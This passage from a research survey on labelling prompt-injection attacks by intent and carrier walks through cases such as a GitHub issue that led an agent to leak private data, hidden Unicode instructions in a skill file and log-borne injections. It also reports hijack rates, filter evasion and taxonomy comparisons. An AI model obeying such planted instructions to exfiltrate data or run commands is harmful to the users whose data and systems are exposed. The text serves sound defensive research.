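A well-known attack on GitHub, the code-hosting site, shows how the category can mislead. GitHub offers a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, and agents can use this server to read and change repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone could file an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository, and the attacker filed one containing an instruction.

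The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the attacker's issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in the public repository through a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The leaked information included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

Despite its name, the "GitHub MCP exploit" does not depend on a faulty or malicious tool. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and stress that the attack works even with fully trusted tools. MCP was only the channel in a chain that runs from tool result to GitHub issue to the issue's text, and the headline label is the last of these, the text. An annotator who chose "MCP" would group this attack with poisoned tool descriptions, which only a tool's publisher can write, whereas any GitHub user could have filed the issue.

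Published accounts of the GitHub MCP attack disagree even about the innermost form of the instruction. The excerpt in Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* is ordinary prose, a complaint that the project's author deserves more recognition, followed by steps to remedy this. Chang and colleagues accordingly label the attack visible. Maloyan and Namiot put the instruction in an HTML comment above a bug report and give it a different target, the login keys on the user's computer. Someone labelling from their paper would record a hidden comment. A filter that strips comments would stop their version but not the original, so annotators should work from the original attack text wherever they can get it.

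### Invisible characters in a skill file

A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, with a main file named SKILL.md. In a case that Chang and colleagues take from Rehberger, the attacker starts with a legitimate skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and adds an instruction in Unicode tag characters, which correspond to ordinary letters but are invisible to a person reading the file. When the user invokes the skill in Claude, the hidden text enters the model's context with the rest of the file and directs Claude to run a command the attacker chose.

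Under the stopping rule, the invisible characters count as construction, because they are another way of writing letters and not an element of Markdown, the format of the file. An HTML comment, by contrast, is an element of its format and would be the innermost carrier. The headline label is therefore the text of a skill file, and the visibility is "hidden". This is a close call, since a filter can delete tag characters as easily as it can delete comments. A benchmark could reasonably give invisible characters their own carrier label, provided that it did so in every case.

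A hidden instruction can still be easy to understand. Chang and colleagues classify this one as directly interpretable because a reviewer could read it in an editor that reveals the characters. Whether the system treated the skill as a trusted source is a separate property, which the carrier label does not show.

### Planted in one place, read in another

In *Read Between The Logs* (2025), Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, described putting instructions in the User-Agent header of a web request, the field in which a browser normally identifies itself. The victim's cloud system recorded the header in its logs. When a defender asked Google's Gemini Cloud Assist to explain the log entry, the assistant passed the attacker's instructions to the model.

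An annotator who had only the attacker's script would call this carrier a request header, and one who had only the model's input would call it a log entry. The headline label is "log entry" because a carrier is defined by what the system reads. A filter in front of the model has to recognise the instruction as part of a log. The header is also worth recording because it shows who could launch the attack (anyone able to send the server a request) and where the victim could have cleaned the text before storing it. INFUSE likewise has separate lists of categories for where attackers plant text and where agents read it.

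Recording only the planting location can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose testers plant instructions in 100 HTML comments, and the agent's browsing tool removes comments when it converts pages to Markdown. The attack success rate will be 0% for any model, even one that would follow every instruction it saw. Testers need to check that the instruction was in the model's input before concluding that the model resisted it.

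*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) studies logs as a carrier for injections against agents that debug cloud software. These agents read logs to find a fault and can run commands to fix it. Applications commonly log the input that caused an error, so an ordinary user can get text into a log by submitting input that triggers one. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) examine similar attacks on the language models that security teams use to analyse logs.

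LogJack has 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls, spread over five kinds of cloud records, including application logs, error reports and the output of automated software builds. Many of the attacks imitate routine repair advice and cite invented company procedures. Shah put the finished records directly into Amazon's cloud services, so the trials do not measure how often an attacker's text would get through a real application's error handling, which might shorten or alter it. Some kinds of record are also harder than others to reach through user input. For example, someone who writes software that the project depends on can reach build output more easily than a user can.

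Each of eight models faced every attack five times, for a total of 160 runs per model. A run counted as hijacked if the agent's first dangerous command was exactly the injected one. When the prompt allowed agents to fix problems, the hijack rate was 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt told agents to report findings and not to carry out fixes, Llama's rate fell to 30.0% and no other model exceeded 1.9%. Newer models have since replaced several of these.

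The controls help explain Llama's result. It ran dangerous commands in 44% of runs on harmless logs, some of which described repairs already completed, so it apparently tends to treat any command in a log as something to do, with or without an attacker. Counting only exact matches misses the attack's influence on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never ran an injected command word for word but ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of attacked runs and in none of the control runs.

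Shah also ran the attacks through commercial and open-source filters. Microsoft's filter and an open-source classifier each detected 1 of the 32, and Google's detected none. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool results. Shah reports that the filters did detect the same instructions without the log formatting around them, but gives no figures. If that is right, the carrier alone determined whether those filters detected an attack, since the attacker's goal and the wording of the instruction were the same.

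## The taxonomies that have been proposed

Researchers, standards bodies and security companies have published dozens of ways to classify prompt injections, using words like "vector" and "technique" for different things. One way to compare the schemes is to change one property of the invoice attack and see which labels change. If the attacker wants a false total instead of the invoice itself, only the intent label should change. If the attacker moves the instruction from an HTML comment to an attachment, only the carrier label should change. Some schemes pass this test, while others merge the two properties in one list or have no label for one of them.

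### Two early classifications

Greshake and colleagues' 2023 classification, which Damianakis and Psounis summarise in a catalogue of 44 schemes, has three separate lists. The injection methods are passive (planting the instruction where a system may retrieve it), active (sending it, for instance by email), user-driven (tricking the user into entering it) and hidden. The threats are information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. The affected parties are end users, developers, automated systems and the model itself.

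Under this scheme, the email attack that steals the invoice is an active injection for information gathering. If the attacker wants a false total instead, the threat changes to manipulated content and the method stays the same, so the scheme passes the first half of the test. It fails the second half because an instruction in an HTML comment and one in an attachment both arrive by email and both count as active. The methods describe only the channel, which is one part of what a carrier label records.

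"Hidden" also overlaps with the other three methods. It covers instructions in images, encoded instructions and instructions that make the model fetch more text, and an attacker could send any of these by email. The paper introduced a new attack and showed how much harm it could do, and broad categories were enough for that purpose.

Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) wrote *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* to give developers a checklist. In 2023 they collected attacks from papers, social media and websites where people shared ways around ChatGPT's restrictions. They kept an attack if several sources documented it well or it worked in their own tests. This left seventeen variations, which they grouped into six direct and four indirect classes.

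The direct classes differ in how the prompt gets around restrictions, for example by obfuscating the text or splitting it into parts. The indirect classes differ in attack vector, and three of them (active, passive and user-driven) share names with Greshake and colleagues' methods. The fourth is poisoning a model's training data, which most later work treats as a separate kind of attack.

Because the two branches follow different rules, the same text can be classified differently depending on how it reaches the model. An obfuscated instruction belongs under "obfuscation" if a user types it, but under "active injection" if an attacker emails it, and the second label doesn't show that the text was obfuscated.

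Rossi and colleagues recorded the objective of every attack they collected, but they did not use it to define the indirect classes. An attack that steals an invoice and one that produces a false total are therefore both active injections. This is enough for a developer working through a checklist, who only needs to know whether outsiders can get instructions in by email. But a success rate for "active injection" would average thefts together with false answers.

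### Research taxonomies of 2025 and 2026

Maloyan and Namiot designed their taxonomy for coding assistants, after reviewing 78 studies. It has three dimensions:

- The delivery vector is direct, indirect (through repository files, documentation or web content) or protocol-level, such as a poisoned tool description or an intercepted connection.
- The modality is text, semantic (relying on the meaning of code) or multimodal, such as images and audio.
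- The propagation is single-shot, persistent or viral.

The indirect vectors are nearly a list of carriers, with separate entries for code comments, rules files and GitHub issues. The GitHub MCP attack rightly appears under poisoned issues and not under MCP. But the list is organized around the software development lifecycle. It counts a README as documentation and a code comment as repository content, although both are found in files in the same repository. It also has no entry for email.

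Maloyan and Namiot cover intent in their threat model, a separate account of what the attacker can do and wants, rather than as a dimension of the taxonomy. The threat model lists five attacker objectives: data exfiltration, code injection, privilege escalation, denial of service and persistence. This keeps intent and carrier apart, but someone who adopts only the taxonomy gets no label for intent. The objectives also reflect the paper's setting, since none of them fits an attack that puts a false total in a summary.

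Some properties appear in two places. Persistence is both an objective and a form of propagation. A false claim to special privileges is a delivery vector when a user types it ("role hijacking") and also a text modality ("hierarchy exploitation").

Experts who agree about what happened in an attack can still label its objective differently. In an attack on GitHub Copilot that Microsoft patched in August 2025, an instruction in an issue or a code comment made the assistant edit its own settings, so that later tool calls ran without the user's approval. Maloyan and Namiot give the objective as privilege escalation, which refers to the change of settings. Damianakis and Psounis describe the same vulnerability as remote code execution, which refers to the attacker's resulting ability to run programs on the victim's machine. On the five-part list of intents, the edited setting is a lasting change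 to the agent, and whatever the attacker then does with it needs a separate label.

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) classify research papers, so their main axis is how the attacker produces the text. Damianakis and Psounis list its values as manual templates, generation by a language model, gradient-based search, genetic search, sampling and structural encoding. This axis is useful for a survey because papers often differ on it.

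Wang and colleagues' primary classification is less useful for describing an attack that has already happened. If someone wrote the invoice instruction by hand, it is a manual template whatever it asks for and wherever it appears. Their five secondary properties capture some of what is missing. One is the security effect, which separates the theft (confidentiality) from the false total (integrity). But an unauthorised payment also harms integrity, so two quite different intents share a value. Another property separates direct, indirect and supply-chain attacks, but it gives emails and web pages the same label.

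Wang and colleagues separately describe five attacks on agents, which they group under the name AgentPI. The difference between two of these, action switching and parameter manipulation, resembles Chang and colleagues' distinction between changing which actions an agent takes and changing only the content of those actions.

McHugh wanted a way to break individual attacks into their parts, and he borrowed the word "carrier" from malware analysis. His model has seven components. Five describe the text: the carrier, concealment, context-break, privilege escalation and payload. The other two are the delivery vector, which is how the content crossed a trust boundary, and the return channel, which is how results get back to the attacker. The return channel can be empty if the attacker needs nothing back.

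This model separates intent from carrier more thoroughly than most, since the attacker's request is part of the payload and the host document has its own field. The return channel is a useful addition because it records how data is stolen, such as through an email or an image address. To compute success rates with the model, a tester would also need a fixed set of values for each component, so that different analysts give similar payloads the same label.

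A 2025 scheme from the security company Palo Alto Networks crosses four kinds of technique with four kinds of impact: goal hijacking, guardrail bypass, information leakage and infrastructure attack. A grid is a good way to record two properties, but the techniques, such as social engineering, mostly concern how the attacker gets the model to comply. The grid does not show whether the instruction was in an email or a web page. Damianakis and Psounis also found goals among the techniques, including remote code execution, which overlaps with the impact "infrastructure attack".

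*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to labelling intent and carrier separately. Its scheme for web pages records the objective, the targeted agent, the placement and the prompting technique. Placement is divided into page headers, the page body and site-wide resources, with further labels for comments, metadata and HTML attributes. An attack's goal can change without changing any of these location labels. The scheme covers only web carriers, so it would need new labels for emails or tool descriptions.

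It includes defensive objectives, which most lists of attacks omit. Site owners, for instance, use injections to protect copyrighted text from automated copying. If such an injection makes an agent abandon its user's task, the intent is disruption, even though the motive is to protect copyright.

Test software can also separate the properties. *pikit* (2026), a toolkit for generating test injections, has one type of component to rewrite an instruction and another to place it in a carrier such as an email, a web page, the metadata of a PDF or a code comment. The rewriting component takes text and returns text, so the software can put any wording in any carrier. With three instructions, four wordings and five carriers, a tester can build 60 cases. Not all will be realistic. An instruction that mentions "this invoice thread" makes sense in an email but would look odd in a code comment, and a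 low success rate there could come from the mismatch.

### Standards and risk lists

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, as a common vocabulary for attacks on all kinds of machine learning, including training-data poisoning. Its section on generative AI sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and by the capability the attacker needs. The objectives are availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise and misuse enablement. An indirect injection requires resource control, which is the ability to change something the model will read.

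The stolen invoice is a privacy compromise and the false total is an integrity violation, so the taxonomy does label intent, though broadly. It has no label for the carrier, because "resource control" applies equally whether the attacker changes an email, a web page or a log. The vocabulary also has to cover attacks during training, which leaves little room for carriers as specific as HTML comments.

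NIST's more detailed techniques for indirect injection mix several properties. "Leaking information from user interactions" is a goal, "knowledge base poisoning" describes where the attacker plants the text, and "injection hiding" describes how the text escapes notice. An attacker who hides an instruction in a company's knowledge base to steal conversations would use all three.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list of risks for language-model applications since 2023. The 2026 entry describes each attack on three axes:

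- The delivery surface is direct input, retrieved content, tool output, a tool connection channel or persistent memory.
- The propagation behaviour is single-shot, multi-step, cross-session or self-replicating across agents.
- The encoding is plain text, an image or other medium, an obfuscated form such as Base64, invisible Unicode characters, or a language with little training data.

The risk list for developers includes outcomes such as disclosure, output manipulation, tool invocation, exfiltration and persistent compromise, but does not classify attacks by them. That is reasonable, because developers mainly need to know where untrusted text can get in. The outcomes would overlap if they were used as intents, since the emailed invoice would count as disclosure, exfiltration and tool invocation. The surfaces overlap too, because most retrieved content is also tool output.

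MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or getting data out. It is useful for describing incidents, which usually involve several techniques. The techniques in the stolen invoice incident would include indirect prompt injection, AI agent tool invocation and exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation.

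The last of these combines the theft with its means. If the invoice leaked through an image address that the application loaded automatically, the analyst would have to use a response-rendering technique instead, although the intent would be the same. An incident responder needs that distinction, because blocking outgoing email would not stop the leak through images. To compare how well systems resist theft in general, a tester would have to group the techniques back together.

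ATLAS has separate techniques for poisoned tools, poisoned memory and planted entries in a retrieval database, but none for the different places in an email where an injection can appear. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides an attack into successive stages, seven in all, from initial access to "actions on objective". The email belongs to the first stage and the theft of the invoice to the last, so the scheme separates delivery from intent, but mainly because they happen at different times.

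### The invoice attack under five schemes

The table lists each scheme's own labels for two goals and two places, and marks where a scheme has no category that fits.

| Scheme | Goal: send the invoice to an outsider | Goal: report a false total | Place: HTML comment in an email | Place: text of an attached file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | Information gathering | Manipulated content | Active method | Active method |
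| Maloyan and Namiot | Data exfiltration | No matching objective | Indirect, no matching subtype | Indirect, no matching subtype |
| McHugh | Payload, with an outgoing email as return channel | Payload, with no return channel | Email as carrier, comment as concealment | File as carrier, no concealment |
| OWASP | Exfiltration | Output manipulation | Retrieved content or tool output | Retrieved content or tool output |
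| MITRE ATLAS | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | Manipulation of trusted output components, at a stretch | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |

The theft translates fairly well between schemes, since each has some way to record a data leak. The false total is harder to translate because ATLAS's nearest technique concerns parts of an answer that users tend to trust, such as citations, and an invoice total is only loosely one of those. Combining incident reports labelled under these schemes would probably undercount false answers, because some of the schemes have no obvious place to record them.

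For the carrier, only McHugh's labels change when the instruction moves to the attachment. The other four would count both cases together.

Translating specific labels into general ones works much better than the reverse. An analyst who knows that the instruction was in an HTML comment in an outsider's email can work out that Greshake and colleagues would call the method active, but could not work out from "active" alone that the instruction was in a comment. ATLAS's exfiltration techniques also differ by the means of theft, so an analyst who recorded only "disclosure" and "HTML comment" could not choose between them.

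The taxonomies disagree particularly about hidden text. McHugh classifies an HTML comment as concealment, Khodayari and colleagues treat it as a place in the page, and Damianakis and Psounis assign it to delivery because the model still receives ordinary text. Damianakis and Psounis classify invisible Unicode characters as construction, while OWASP classifies them as encoding. ATLAS's "LLM prompt obfuscation" includes both encoded text and text hidden only by how a page displays it. Two correct reports on the same attacks could therefore give very different numbers of "obfuscated" injections.

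Memory causes a similar problem. OWASP's entry lists persistent memory as a delivery surface, cross-session spread as a propagation behaviour and persistent compromise as an outcome. The Copilot attack with the Einstein biography would get all three labels. A single "memory attacks" column in a table would combine attacks that write to memory with attacks that start from it.

Chang and colleagues object more broadly that earlier taxonomies classify only the attacker's side and leave out the user's task and the system's policies. McHugh's seven components, for example, would describe an instruction to pay an invoice the same way whether or not the user had asked for the payment. Defining intent in terms of what the user authorised solves this problem, but adding a carrier label does not.

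### A comparison of 44 schemes

Damianakis and Psounis made the largest comparison so far. They read every taxonomy, standard and label scheme for prompt injections and jailbreaks that they could find from 2022 to September 2026, and copied out the categories of 44 of them word for word. Their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six classes and covers only construction, meaning how the attacker's text works on the model. They assigned each category that described construction to one or more of these classes, and recorded which other property each remaining category described.

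Of the 1,488 categories, 779 fitted at least one class of construction. The other 709 (48%) were based on delivery, goal, the method of finding an attack, the stage of an attack, the trust level of a source, the target, the reason the model fails or the attacker's access to the model. The 709 therefore include more than intents and carriers. For example, NIST's "white-box attacks" category concerns what the attacker knows about the model.

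The 709 also leave out some mixed categories. If a category described construction but depended partly on something else, Damianakis and Psounis placed it in a class and noted the other property. NIST's "inhibiting capabilities", for example, describes a goal, stopping the model from using some function, but the usual method is to tell the model that the function is forbidden. Such categories are counted in the 779, so the split understates how often a single label combines two properties.

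Long lists influence these totals more than short ones, since one scheme has 29 techniques and another has five attack types. Damianakis and Psounis also did the sorting themselves, and the result supports their claim that six classes are enough. They published the whole mapping, so others can check individual decisions. Errors in a few dozen placements would not change the main finding that categories for construction and categories for other properties are about equally common.

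Their detailed table of 29 schemes gives more direct evidence on intent and carrier. It marks the properties that each scheme includes besides construction. Sixteen schemes have categories for both goal and delivery, five for goal only, four for delivery only and four for neither. Several of the schemes without delivery categories deal with jailbreaks or direct injections, where the attacker types the text and there is little to record about delivery.

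A scheme can have both kinds of category without merging them. Greshake and colleagues' scheme has a mark for each kind, but it lists methods and threats separately. NIST's scheme also has both marks, but its list of techniques for indirect injection mixes goals with the places where an injection is planted. A reader therefore has to look at the lists, not just the table, to see how many schemes pass the test.

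A mixed list can distort a benchmark's counts, depending on how annotators use it. Suppose a benchmark has three labels for goals and four for places, all in a single list, and each attack gets one label. An annotator then has to file an emailed theft under either "theft" or "email". If annotators choose "email" half the time, the count under "theft" will miss half of the emailed thefts. If the labels are split into two lists and each attack gets one from each, the same seven labels distinguish twelve kinds of attack.

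Allowing several labels per attack would also solve most of the problem, since an annotator could choose both "theft" and "email". Many of the schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compared allow this. But if an attack is labeled "theft" and has no carrier label, readers can't tell whether the carrier was missing from the list or the annotator forgot to record it. Requiring one value from each list, with "other" and "unknown" among the options, lets readers tell these cases apart.

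## How to label one attack on both axes

Suppose a user asks the assistant only to summarise the email thread about the invoice. An outsider has replied to the thread, and the HTML of the reply contains a comment worded like a note from the finance department, with an instruction to forward the invoice to an outside address and leave the forwarding out of any summary.

An annotator who saw only the comment's text could tell that someone wants an email sent, but not whether the user also wanted it sent or whether the assistant can read HTML comments. A usable record of the attack therefore has to include more than the attacker's words.

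### What counts as one attack

The annotation unit is what receives a label. Here it could be the text of the comment, a template with a gap for the address, the attack paired with a user task, or a single run of the assistant. Chang and colleagues label the complete input to a session, which consists of the injected instruction, the user's task and the relevant facts about the system, such as its tools and memory. This unit also suits intent and carrier labels, because intent depends on what the user authorised and carrier depends on what the system reads.

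A single run is a poor unit to label, because runs of the same case differ only in outcome. Outcomes belong in a separate list attached to the case.

Counts can differ enormously depending on whether the labels apply to scenarios or individual attacks. LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant, produced 208,095 unique attack samples. Chang and colleagues label its four scenarios, because the scenario determines the attacker's goal. Damianakis and Psounis study wording, which differs between entries with the same goal, so they drew 4,000 attacks at random from 58,866 templates and labelled each one. Both choices make sense, but a claim that "half of the attacks aim at disclosure" could refer to two scenarios or to about a hundred thousand samples.

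When an attack lasts for more than one session, the annotator also has to choose which session to label. In the benchmark Trojan Hippo, an injection stores an instruction in the agent's memory, where it does nothing until the user raises a related subject in a later session. Chang and colleagues label the session in which the injection arrives, so they mark these attacks as unrelated to the user's topic. An annotator who labelled the later session would mark them as related. For intent and carrier, a practical solution is to keep one record for each session in which the agent reads the instruction, and to give all records of the same attack a shared number.

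### From the email to the carrier

The annotator needs two copies of the content, one as the attacker sent it and one as the model received it. Here the mail tool returns raw HTML, so the HTML comment appears in both copies and the view is "raw HTML". The chain runs from tool result to email to HTML comment, and the headline label is the innermost form, "HTML comment".

Often there is no copy of the input the model received. A benchmark's documentation might specify only that the assistant reads emails. "Unknown" is then a better entry for the input format than "raw HTML", even if the attack would be pointless unless the model received the raw HTML. The annotator can still record the HTML comment as the place where the attacker planted the text.

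Chang and colleagues handle missing information the same way for their nine properties. AgentDojo does not specify whether the system trusts the content that holds its injections, so they leave the source label unknown for every AgentDojo case. Their labelling software checks what information is available before it queries a language model, and it omits any property that the model would have to guess. The model may not answer "unknown", so it cannot give that answer when a case is merely difficult.

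A missing capability is different from missing information. Suppose the comment also contained an instruction to save a rule in memory, and the assistant is known to have no memory. Under Chang and colleagues' rules, the annotator can rule out the label for changes to the agent's stored state. An intent label should stay, because the attacker still wanted a lasting change. The record should also note that the attack cannot succeed on this system, or its failure will look as if the assistant resisted it.

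Carrier categories can also overlap. Nguyen and colleagues use five categories for where attackers plant text: file names, file content, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Text in a configuration file is also file content, so annotators need to know which category takes priority. Damianakis and Psounis resolve similar overlaps between types of wording by choosing the more specific type. If annotators applied that rule to carriers, they would label an instruction in a configuration file as a configuration-file attack.

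Software can do part of this labeling. INFUSE classifies everything the agent reads during a run into one of 12 types, such as a log, an error message or a configuration file. These types are too broad to identify an HTML comment, but the software that plants a benchmark's instructions can record exactly where it put each one. People mainly need to judge the carrier for attacks collected from elsewhere.

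### From the request to the intent

The immediate request is to send an email to the outside address with the invoice attached. If the annotator writes this down in neutral words before choosing an intent, other annotators can check the choice against it.

The next step is to remove whatever the user had already asked for. Chang and colleagues instruct their labelling model to discard any part of the injection that repeats or imitates normal completion of the user's task, and to keep what the attacker adds, changes or replaces. The model then separates the main objective from supporting deception, such as a cover story or a reply dictated by the attacker.

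In the invoice case, the main objective is to get the invoice forwarded. Imitating the finance department is a supporting deception, so it counts as part of the attack's construction. The email is only a means of getting the invoice to the outsider, so the intent is disclosure.

The instruction to leave the forwarding out of the summary gets no label of its own. It is harder to classify because it could look like an attempt to falsify the answer, but it would do no harm by itself. If the assistant never forwarded the invoice, a summary that didn't mention forwarding would be accurate.

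If the attack also included an instruction to report a false total, that instruction would get its own intent label, because it would mislead the user even if no email left the mailbox. The record would then list both disclosure and falsified answer, each with its own success check, because either can happen without the other. The attack would count in two rows of a table of results by intent, so the row counts would add up to more than the number of attacks. Someone designing a new benchmark can avoid this by making two separate cases, but someone labelling a real attack has to keep both intents.

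How specific the intent categories should be depends on who will use them. The labels recorded for each attack should be more specific than those in the reported results, because specific labels are easier to merge than broad ones are to split. Nguyen and colleagues keep more specific labels in their attack files and merge them into five threat categories for the paper. For example, "credential exfiltration" and "system file exfiltration" both become data exfiltration. Specific labels should come from a fixed list, though. The files contain both "system corruption" and "corrupting systems", which look like two names for the same thing.

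One of the five merged categories is "supply chain attack", which includes attacks that make the agent install a malicious package. This category describes a route and leaves the intent open, since the package might steal data or give the attacker lasting control. To label these ten attacks by intent, an annotator would have to work out what each package is for.

Some attacks will fit none of the five intents. For example, an instruction might make the assistant do a long calculation for the attacker at the user's expense, which leaks nothing, falsifies nothing and may not delay the summary. The annotator should label such an attack "other" and add a short description, so that others can later check whether similar attacks recur. Damianakis and Psounis add a class to their own taxonomy only if, among other conditions, it recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.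 A threshold like that allows a new category for a common kind of attack without adding one for every odd case.

### The same comment with another user task

If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice instead of summarising the thread, the comment's intent is still disclosure. But if the user asks it to forward the invoice to that same outside address, perhaps because it belongs to their accountant, sending it is authorised and the case is no longer an attack with that intent. The headline carrier is an HTML comment in all three cases. Only the outer part of the chain might change, for example if the assistant opened the message with a different tool for the new task.

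Copying one label to every case that uses the same injected text is therefore risky for intent, but mostly safe for the headline carrier. Chang and colleagues' version of the AgentDojo workspace has 560 cases, which pair 40 user tasks with 14 attacker goals. An annotator could give each goal a provisional intent, then check all 560 pairings for exceptions. Without that check, some harmless cases would stay in the attack set, and an assistant that did what its user asked in those cases would count as compromised.

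### The finished record

| Field | Entry for the invoice attack |
|---|---|
| Annotation unit | This injected instruction with this user task, on this assistant |
| User task | Summarise the email thread about the invoice |
| Source | An outsider who knows the user's address |
| Carrier chain | Tool result → email → HTML comment |
| Headline carrier | HTML comment |
| View | Raw HTML |
| Immediate request | Email the invoice to an outside address and leave this out of the summary |
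| Intent | Disclosure |
| Construction | Poses as the finance department |
| Realised outcome | Separate list, one entry for each run |

The record should also include or link to the original text, since later annotators may want to correct a label or split a category.

Outcomes need separate labelling rules. Nguyen and colleagues use three labels for a run in their study with human annotators. The agent complied if the injection changed what it did or decided to do, even partly or without success. The agent recognised and refused the injection if it showed that it knew the instruction was illegitimate and did not act on it. Otherwise, the agent was unaffected. By this definition, an assistant that sends the invoice to a mistyped address has complied, although the attack's success check would record a failure.

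The outcome field should show separately whether the agent followed the instruction and whether the attacker got the result, since both answers are useful. INFUSE scores runs with a language-model judge that reads the transcript and a program that checks for traces of the attack, such as a changed file. The two disagreed on 10.8% of 41,824 runs. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 disagreements. When only the judge reported a compromise, the agent had usually started to follow the instruction without finishing. When only the program reported one, it had usually mistaken the agent's ordinary work for a trace of the attack, for instance when the agent wrote a file that the task required anyway.

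### Measuring agreement

If two people label the same attacks separately and often disagree, the rules are unclear or the cases are hard. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of attacks to which both give the same label. Some of it would occur by chance. If each person labels a random half of the attacks "disclosure", both will choose it for about 25% of the attacks and neither will for another 25%, so they will agree on about half without reading any of them.

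Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 80% observed agreement and 50% chance agreement, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Chance agreement is higher when one label dominates. If both annotators label 90% of attacks "disclosure", they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 80% would then be slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.11. Intent labels could easily be this lopsided, because many benchmarks consist largely of one or two kinds of attack.

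Kappa is also sensitive to single disagreements when a label applies to almost all or almost none of the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis compared a model's labels with a person's on 300 attacks. The model and the person disagreed once about "instruction manipulation", which covers 98% of the sample, and kappa was 0.92. They disagreed four times about "structural spoofing", which covers a little over half, and kappa was 0.97. Readers need the raw agreement and the frequency of each label to interpret kappa.

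Labelling on two axes compounds disagreement. If two annotators agree on the intent of 90% of attacks and on the carrier of 90%, and the disagreements are independent, they agree on both labels for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Independence matters little here, because the figure must lie between 80%, if the two kinds of disagreement never fall on the same attack, and 90%, if they always do.

The effect is worst in cells with few attacks, where a cell is a combination of one intent and one carrier. Suppose that 19% of 1,000 attacks are in the wrong cell of a table with five intents and nine carriers, and that the misplaced attacks are spread evenly. A cell that should contain 10 attacks will lose about 2 and gain about 4, so about a third of the attacks in it will be misplaced. A cell that should contain 200 will lose about 38 and gain 3 or 4, so it will be too small, but nearly all the attacks in it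 will belong there.

This is another reason to let software record the carrier when the benchmark plants the instruction itself. If the carrier is certain, agreement on the pair stays at 90%, the same as for the intent label alone.

### How well models assign labels

Language models can label thousands of attacks cheaply, so researchers have begun to compare the models' labels with human ones. Chang and colleagues made this comparison on 1,049 cases with four OpenAI models. They left out the source label, assigned two properties by fixed rules and had the models judge the rest. Each model had to give a short reason for its label. Labelling the whole set cost $0.91 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $25.95 with GPT-5.5, the most expensive of the four.

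The fixed rules matched the human labels in every case. They determined whether an attack is split across several inputs and whether a reader would need to decode it. Software can mostly detect both from the format of the data. Accuracy on the other properties varied with the model and the benchmark. The three newer models were generally better than GPT-5.4-mini at judging whether an attack is related to the user's topic and whether it leaves the user's task intact, especially in the banking cases. Luna did about as well as the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra on most properties.

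Chang and colleagues discuss two properties that depend particularly on interpretation. One is topic relation, because a topic can be defined broadly or narrowly. They treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but a travel company might reasonably consider them the same. The other is intended effect (whether the attack changes the agent's actions or only their content), which depends on what the user authorised and how the system divides functions among its tools. An attack that needs both a balance check and a payment adds a new action if separate tools handle them, but not if one tool does both.

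Intent labels have the same problem. Whether an action counts as unauthorised depends on how broadly the annotator reads the user's request, and using a more capable model won't fix this if the labelling rules don't define how broadly to read it.

One of the published disagreements comes from such a rule. A user wanted to move a physiotherapy appointment, and the injection made cancelling an appointment depend on the result of a sum in the text. Luna labelled the attack conditional. The human label is unconditional because the answer to the sum was already settled. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's label would be right under a convention that counts every stated condition.

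The 1,049 cases also provide less evidence than 1,049 independent cases would, because all but 100 come from AgentDojo, which reuses each attacker goal with many user tasks. A model that mislabels one workspace goal every time will get 40 cases wrong. Chang and colleagues also do not report how many people produced the human labels or how often they agreed, so a mismatch between the model's label and the human label could come from a model error or from a case on which people would also disagree.

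### One reference annotator

Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label the construction of 8,663 attacks, using six broad classes and 34 narrower techniques, and quote the words that justified each label. To check the labels, Damianakis then labelled 300 of the attacks without seeing the model's labels or the dataset each attack came from.

They report the match as micro-F1, which pools all the labels and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the person also gave) with recall (the share of the person's labels that the model found). For techniques, precision was 0.90 and recall was 0.94, for a micro-F1 of 0.92. For classes, micro-F1 was 0.97.

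An attack can have several labels, and these scores give credit for partial matches. The model and the person chose exactly the same set of classes for 87.3% of attacks, but exactly the same set of techniques for only 56%. For classes, they agreed on 97.7% of the individual yes-or-no decisions. If the six decisions per attack were independent, they would agree on all six for about 87% of attacks (0.977⁶), which is close to the observed rate.

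A small number of errors can also shift a total if most of them go in the same direction. The model's "social engineering" label matched the person's on 95.7% of attacks, but the model applied the label more often, marking 66.6% of the LLMail-Inject sample as social engineering. Damianakis and Psounis added the average difference between the human and model labels in the checked attacks, which lowered the estimate to 59.3%. Anyone who labels intents with a model could correct the totals in the same way with a few hundred human labels.

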